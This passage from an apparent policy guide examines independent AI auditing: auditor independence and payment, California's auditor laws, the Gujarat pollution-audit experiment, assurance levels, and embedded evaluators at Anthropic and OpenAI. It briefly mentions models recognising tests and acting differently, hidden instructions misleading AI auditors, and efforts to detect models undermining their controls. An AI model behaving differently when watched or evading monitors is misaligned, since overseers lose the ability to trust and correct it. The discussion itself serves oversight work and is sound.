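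Logging can also follow a common format, and Australia's list would suit a bank or a hospital with few changes. But they need to keep logs for different lengths of time. A hospital knows within days whether a patient needed intensive care, while a bank may not learn for years whether a borrower will default. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, nobody could do the outcomes analysis.

Every sector also needs a named owner for each system, and someone outside the development team who can criticise the system and get it changed. Banking describes this second role best, under the term "effective challenge", and hospitals and government agencies could adopt that description almost word for word. They would still have to find people to do the work, and a district hospital might have only one overworked analyst where a large bank may have a whole department of validators.

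An error tolerance set for one sector does not carry over to another, because the same mistake can do different amounts of harm. Suppose a bank and a benefits agency use the same fraud-detection software, and each wrongly flags 1 percent of honest people. The bank's customer may only have to confirm a payment by text message. The benefits claimant may go without rent money for a month while an official reviews the file. That error rate could be acceptable at the bank but intolerable at the agency, unless the agency keeps paying claimants during the review.

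Outcome measures also have to differ, because a bank counts defaults, a hospital counts cases of sepsis and a probation service counts new offences. Some of these outcomes are harder to observe than others. A lender can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a probation service can't see whether someone who stayed in prison would have reoffended outside. Hospitals usually learn what happened to both the patients a tool flagged and those it didn't, so they have less excuse for not checking its predictions.

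The legal tests may be the hardest part to standardise. Researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling, but the probation service thought there was enough scientific evidence to keep them. Using postcodes in a credit model could amount to unlawful discrimination against a neighbourhood, while in a model that predicts asthma attacks they might be a reasonable stand-in for air pollution. A shared framework can require the developer to list the variable and explain why it is included, but the auditor will need someone who knows the sector's law to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

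## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

The hospital with the triage tool needs an auditor who understands both emergency medicine and machine learning, and who is free to give the developer bad news. The hospital can check competence by asking who will do the work, what they have audited before, and whether they have ever failed a system. Independence is harder to judge from outside, because an auditor with no shares in the developer may still have reasons to be lenient.

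The auditor may want next year's contract, or it may have helped design the procedures it is now checking. Its staff may have worked for the developer, or may hope to. Auditors of the most capable models also need the company's goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that this dependence can pressure evaluators to soften their findings. Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR employee-like access in October 2026, but even METR works there at the company's invitation.

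### Certification bodies and who checks them

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for these bodies when they audit AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under the general standard, a certification body cannot certify a management system it has advised the client on, and the people who carried out the audit cannot decide whether to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know about it.

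Certification bodies show through accreditation that they meet these standards. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, reviews a certification body's procedures and watches its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a customer in one country can rely on a certificate issued in another.

A firm without accreditation can usually sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a customer should check that the certificate carries an accreditation body's mark and that the accreditation covers this standard. The developer pays the certification body, which in turn pays the accreditation body, so each checker earns fees from the organisation it checks.

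### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary mark of quality, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and choosing how to measure them. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. A designated organisation can accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. Illinois has a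 similar rule for the auditors of frontier developers.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must take into account failures to follow standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's integrity or competence. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

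SB 813 does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Developers may do so mainly for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the bill under which the state would have published an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that go well beyond the minimum legal requirements. The final law sets criteria for auditors but omits that standard.

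AB 1405 is stricter. The agency must open a register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors can offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows SB 53 would presumably count, but a hospital's private test of its triage tool might not.

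To register, an auditor submits its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not set an exam or tell the agency to judge an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number, so the number does not show that the auditor is competent.

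By law, registered auditors cannot audit their own work or assign someone to an audit if that person held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the auditee in the past 12 months. They also cannot punish employees who report violations to the state. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

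The rule on auditors going to work for the companies they audit is weak. An earlier draft banned them from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bans job talks only during the audit. A lead auditor could deliver a favourable report and ask the developer for a job days later. Licensed accountants are also exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow those of their profession, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

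The software industry opposed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on a draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. The Chamber said a register without such standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust.

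Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that AI poses significant risks without effective guardrails, CIO Dive reports. At the hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said businesses would not work without audited financial statements, and compared AI audits to them. OpenAI supported both laws. BABL AI also supported AB 1405, but it has a commercial interest because it sells AI audits.

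The Chamber of Commerce has a point, because the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But customers can at least use a register to find out who the auditors are and where to complain about them. The best evidence on whether rules like these change what auditors report comes from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

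Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. This was well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably invented at least some of their readings.

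Together with the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
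- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The approximate shares below follow from the published regression results.

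| | Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. If every violation the auditors reported was real, auditors under the old system reported only about 35 percent of the readings over the limit, while the assigned auditors under the new system reported about 86 percent. The gap was even wider for particulates, a type of air pollution. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 percent of plants broke the particulate limit, but ordinary audits caught only 7 percent.

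The plants also cut their pollution. When the researchers measured emissions themselves about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, had made the largest cuts.

Many firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it had been assigned to the plant. The change is therefore unlikely to be explained by more honest firms joining the new system. Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

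The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together except the bonus, which came a year later. The regulator found the results convincing enough to approve a similar reform in 2012 and introduce it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that funds such evaluations.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But AI has the same basic problem, because a developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different auditor next year. Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of decertification, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale, so California's register is unlikely to do much better by itself.

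The experiment's findings should apply best to audits that someone else can repeat. A second team could run the same version of the triage tool on the same patient records and should get the same results. But when an Illinois auditor concludes that a developer "substantially complied" with the law, there is no equivalent measurement to check. Two careful auditors might disagree, so a bonus for matching the second auditor's conclusion could reward conventional opinions more than accurate ones.

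Rechecks would still catch an auditor who skipped the work, if the auditor had enough clients. Suppose a regulator randomly rechecks one audit in five. A firm that fakes ten audits of hiring tools has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8^10). A firm that fakes audits of two frontier developers has only a 36 percent chance, so the regulator would probably have to recheck at least part of every frontier developer's audit.

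Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 34 audit firms working in the second year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can currently assess the most capable models. Developers might reasonably object to an auditor who had just seen a rival's unreleased model. Even so, if a regulator picked one of three qualified auditors, the developer could no longer choose the most lenient one.

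### Enron, Wirecard and the limits of oversight

Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest for much longer. When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that the consulting meant Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design. They also cite Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as a case where relying on a large client may have distorted the auditor's incentives.

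After Enron, the US Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB decides which firms can audit listed companies, inspects their work, and investigates and fines them. But the companies still pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the final law did not require it.

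The PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly found a lack of attention to detail in financial audits, and a box-ticking approach that could miss serious problems. These inspections can show that an auditor skipped a required step, but they are less likely to show that the auditor should have asked a different question. They also usually come after investors have relied on the audit. Audits have not been good at detecting deliberate fraud either. If an AI company hides a dangerous test result from its auditor, it may well deceive the auditor's inspector too, because the inspector starts from the auditor's file.

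Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit that could accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their accreditation, under standards that governments approve. They suggest, as one inspection method, having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This resembles the repeat visits in Gujarat and would be a much better test than reading the first auditor's file. To stop the industry from capturing the body, they would give outsiders significant representation on its board.

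Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the auditee pay. The money could come instead from insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. An insurer would lose money if it underestimated a risk it covered, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit, but it may not care about harms outside the policy. A regulator's fund is the closest to what worked in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between the options, as there is little evidence on most of them, but they called for progress by the end of 2026.

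If developers keep paying their auditors, limiting how much an auditor earns from any one client would help protect its independence. In other fields the threshold is typically 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. An AI auditor that earned equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent, and eleven to stay below 10. Few companies build frontier models, so an auditor of those models would have to take on other work, such as auditing hiring tools.

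### Grading independence

The independence rules in California's laws and ISO/IEC 42006 concern people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that such rules are not enough when an auditor uses AI to audit an AI agent. Suppose a bank hires an outside firm to audit an agent that pays invoices, and the firm uses a language model to read the agent's logs. If the agent runs on the same model, a hidden instruction in an invoice that misleads the agent may also mislead the auditor. And if the bank's staff can edit the logs, even an honest auditor may reach the wrong conclusion.

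Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who audits | Technical base | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model and version, with the same tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the agent's provider controls |
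| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No shared AI component, or ordinary software checks that anyone can repeat | Records made in a protected computing environment, so that invented entries show as well |

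The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 overall if it used the auditee's model and relied on the agent's own account.

The technical base matters because auditors who share a blind spot add little to one another. If an agent and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

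If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults, both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time when their errors are unrelated, but 5.5 percent of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Adding AI reviewers does not solve this, because n reviewers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

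They also calculate what share of the faults an agent missed would be caught and reported under different arrangements, for whichever of four types of fault the audit handles worst. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model, with tamper-evident logs, would catch and report 8.9 percent. An internal team with a separate technical base and the best evidence would catch and report 51.6 percent. This seems to suggest that a company should pay for different technology before it hires an outsider.

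However, Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's inputs without measuring them. They assume that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90 percent of what it finds, and an internal team 60 percent. In Gujarat, auditors chosen by the plants reported only about 35 percent of violations, partly because some had probably not taken the measurements. If that figure replaced the 90 percent, the score of an outside firm with the best technology and evidence would fall from 77 to about 30 percent, so payment could matter much more than the model suggests.

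The scales are still useful as a set of questions. A report could give all three grades separately with little extra work, and Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend this because a single grade hides large differences. Even three high grades would not show that the auditor was competent or had tested the right things.

### The shortage of auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in safety evaluations of the most capable models had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research, another nonprofit, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with over 100 technical staff, but it is a government body that developers cannot hire. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist".

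Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of experts, since many of the people who understand these models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor cannot own shares in the auditee, but other team members can if they disclose them. Someone who recently left the company could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. This seems sensible while experts are scarce, as long as the lead auditor knows enough to challenge the specialists. Otherwise, a reputable accounting firm could end up signing an opinion that came from the developer's former employee.

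Universities are another source of auditors, since researchers and graduate students often have the technical skills and could learn audit methods through a short accreditation course. Small audit firms may need some legal protection for honest work. If a developer could sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, a firm might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow good practice, so careless ones would remain liable.

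The UK plans to turn AI assurance into a profession, as Ghanem and Al-Bander mention. Under the government's September 2025 roadmap, a group of professional and standards bodies will first draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need. Formal certification could follow. The skills framework should help a hospital tell a trained auditor from an untrained one. But Gujarat's auditors already had the right qualifications, so the UK will also have to decide who should choose and pay the auditors it trains.

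## Setting the scope and getting access

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the auditee have to agree on its scope (what the auditor will examine) and on access (what the auditor can see and whom they can talk to). Scope and access limit each other. For example, an auditor who can only send questions to a model will learn little about the company that trained it, even if the contract covers "safety practices".

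### Model, system, deployment or organisation

An audit can cover a model, a system, a deployment or a whole organisation. For the triage tool, the model is the trained component that turns vital signs and notes into an urgency level. The system also includes the software around the model, such as the screen that shows the ranking. The deployment is that system in one hospital, with its nurses, patients and other computers. The organisation is the whole developer, including any versions of the tool it has not released.

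A sensible way to choose what to audit is to write down what the report's readers want to know, then pick the smallest unit that could provide the answer. If they want to know whether the tool ranks patients correctly, an audit of the system may be enough. If they want to know whether the sickest patients see a doctor sooner, the auditor has to examine the deployment. If they want to know whether the developer would catch a bad update before release, testing the current version can't answer that.

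A broader audit costs more and needs more people to cooperate. For example, the hospital holds the staffing records and the developer holds the training data, and neither can see what the other has. If the developer licenses another company's language model to read the nurse's notes, the auditor may be able to test that model only by sending it text. A hospital has the most leverage before it signs the purchase contract, so the contract should guarantee the auditor's access, including to anything the developer gets from its suppliers.

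### Judging the whole from one part

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion that comes from judging a whole system by only part of it or by a simplified version. Suppose the triage model puts 97 percent of patients who later need intensive care in the two most urgent levels. The hospital's paging software alerts a doctor only after a nurse confirms the ranking, and on busy nights nurses confirm 80 percent of rankings within ten minutes. If the delays are unrelated to whether the ranking is right, a prompt alert goes out for only 0.97 × 0.80, or about 78 percent, of the patients who need it. An auditor who reported 97 percent for the model would be correct, but the hospital would make an abstraction error if it used that figure to describe its emergency department.

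The usual scoping mistake with the most capable models is to judge a company by the model it is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

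Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Their list of risks covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This is far broader than the catastrophic risks in the Illinois law, and an audit that tried to cover all of it in a few weeks would probably be shallow. They accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area as long as audits together cover everything, but it is not clear who would check the combined coverage.

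### How much is known about auditing whole systems

Engineers in other industries have long audited the way components work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An update to the aircraft's control software had been released without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to handle the resulting errors. Checking each component separately could easily have missed this combination of problems. Outside auditors in aerospace follow an established standard and look for evidence at the level where a fault would occur, so they test the whole system when a fault could occur at that level.

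To find out whether AI audits examine the integration of systems, Davis and colleagues collected 4,259 documents on AI audits. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened 2,791 and kept the 58 that treated integration as a central part of the audit. Of these, 38 (65.5 percent) proposed or outlined an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Only 17 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI. Healthcare was the most common field, with 20 documents.

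The auditors in the review were often not independent, as auditors are traditionally expected to be, and few of the methods targeted risks specific to integration. Davis and colleagues also cite a count of responsible AI measures in which more than 57 percent targeted the model and 3 percent targeted the full system. Their searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses almost everything evaluators have done inside AI companies since then.

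Davis and colleagues sort the places where integration can fail into three kinds, which would make a useful checklist for the triage auditor:

- Between components: the hospital's records might store temperature in Fahrenheit while the model expects Celsius.
- Between the system and its surroundings: nurses might stop rechecking patients whom the tool has ranked low.
- Between several systems: the software that assigns beds might treat the tool's ranking as a diagnosis.

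A supplier can also cause a failure without any fault in its model. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. An auditor who tested only Claude's answers would have had no reason to ask how Belo would operate without Claude.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Once the scope is clear, the auditor can work out what access it requires. The main kinds are as follows.

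| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Permission to send inputs and read the outputs | Failures the auditor thinks to look for, and different treatment of similar people | Why the system fails, and whether it behaves the same way outside a test |
| Partial internals | Some data from inside the model, such as the probability of each answer, its raw written reasoning, or earlier versions from training | Near misses, signs that the model has noticed the test, and when in training a fault appeared | Causes that do not show up in the data provided |
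| Full internals | The trained model and its code, with permission to take it apart and retrain it | What a thief could make the model do after removing its safeguards, and sometimes tendencies that its outputs hide | What the company knew and decided |
| Documents and staff | Test results, incident records, minutes and interviews | Warnings that managers ignored, and tests that nobody ran | Whether the records are complete and the staff candid |

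If the triage auditor could only query the tool, they could invent pairs of patients who differ only in age and see whether the tool ranks them differently. If they could also see the tool's probabilities, they might find that it put an 80-year-old in the second most urgent level by a margin of 51 to 49, so a slightly different note from the nurse could have changed the result. But the auditor would need documents or interviews to learn that an engineer had reported the problem in January and a manager had put off the repair.

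Querying a system is also a poor way to rule out rare failures. If an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen queries and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries). For a chatbot that handles 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean about 10,000 failures a day.

An auditor can have a great deal of one of the four kinds of access and none of another. OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5. METR (2025) based its review of an Anthropic risk report partly on internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and saw scores for unreleased models, but neither requested nor received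 access to try the models itself. METR could learn things from the records that no tester could, but it had to trust that the scores were right.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since someone could steal their secrets from an auditor's laptop. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know the details, and they discuss the model by codename. METR's *Updates* also records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case.

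When information is too sensitive to hand over, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Reading on the premises is common in other fields. AI summaries would need their own checks, because an auditor who sees only a summary cannot tell what the AI left out.

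### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the developers of the most capable models. The levels differ in how much auditors can examine and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness in January 2026 |
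|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the suggested starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | More about the risks from the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
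| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | More still, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3, with methods that work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor might test a new model thoroughly and never learn that the company was using a more powerful one internally. An AAL-2 auditor would ask about internal models and could check the answers against documents, but a company that wanted to hide a model could leave it out of the documents too.

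To rule that out, an auditor would presumably have to account for the company's computing power. Suppose its chips could have carried out 10^27 operations during the year, and the company's records cover 7 × 10^26. The remaining 3 × 10^26 would be enough to train a secret model above the Illinois threshold. The auditor would need to find out, without relying on the company's word, whether the chips had been idle, serving customers or training something. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research on ways to do this and to pilot AAL-3, then AAL-4.

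Their estimates of readiness have held up fairly well. Within months, evaluators had moved at least partly beyond AAL-1. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they used internally. The assessment covered the companies as well as their models, so evaluators could not have done it with access to public products alone. Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have since gained more access. But each of these projects covers only some of a company's risks, whereas AAL-2 requires a more holistic assessment. None of them comes close to AAL-4, because the companies decide what the evaluators can see.

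### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. The companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see that information and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. It also reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging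 Face, cautioned that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms in more detail. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

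OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations instead of one, each with a narrower task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work seems closer to consulting than to auditing.

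The other two have published their terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the nonprofit Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's October terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Embedded staff for six weeks from early December |
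| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts |
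| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other rules on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
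| What the evaluator can disclose about its limits | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

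Under the rules at OpenAI, if an engineer tells Apollo Research that the company skipped a safety test, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence turns up. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say in whether its own employees' testimony is published. Apollo Research can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, but readers may not learn much from this without knowing what the claim was.

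The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. Apollo Research's main argument for working inside companies is that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal model but not tell the public what it finds. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, which is better than having no one to appeal to, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

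Even so, these are better terms than outside testers had a year earlier. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that testers who examined a model before release needed its approval to publish their results. It also had the final say on what its own published account of the model included. Apollo Research and Transluce will now write their own reports, and can explain publicly what they could not examine.

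### What the public learned from METR's work at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of whether deep access leads to public accountability. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If models start to improve their successors very quickly, outsiders may have little time to notice a danger. They cannot measure the speed from public releases, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

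Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's review of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

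Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

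These ranges are wide, so a reader would want to see what else persuaded METR to settle on two, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. Brinsa reports that METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

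Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would be valuable to its rivals, and publishing it could add to the danger if faster AI development is itself dangerous. But a company could use the same argument to withhold the evidence on almost any question about how quickly it is advancing, which is what the public most needs to know in this case.

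The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so it does not show how they will work. It let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the categories in the announcement. Information that might help a competitor is a wider category than customer data or legal advice, so some of these redactions might not be allowed under the narrower terms. METR's next reports should show whether they are.

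Redaction on this scale can also be avoided. METR stated that, in the four-company pilot in early 2026, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases noted in the report. The pilot covered the risk of AI agents acting outside their developers' control, while the later assessment covered the speed of research. Companies may well be more willing to reveal a safety problem than a commercial advantage. If so, an auditor should negotiate redaction rights separately for each question, before seeing any evidence.

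Despite the redactions, METR's access improved what the public knows. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic was more hesitant. It put the central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

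No outsider could have made these corrections from Anthropic's public statements. In Bovens's terms, METR could question Anthropic and pass judgement on the answers. The public could read the judgement but could not check most of the reasons for it, and nobody in the arrangement could impose consequences.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

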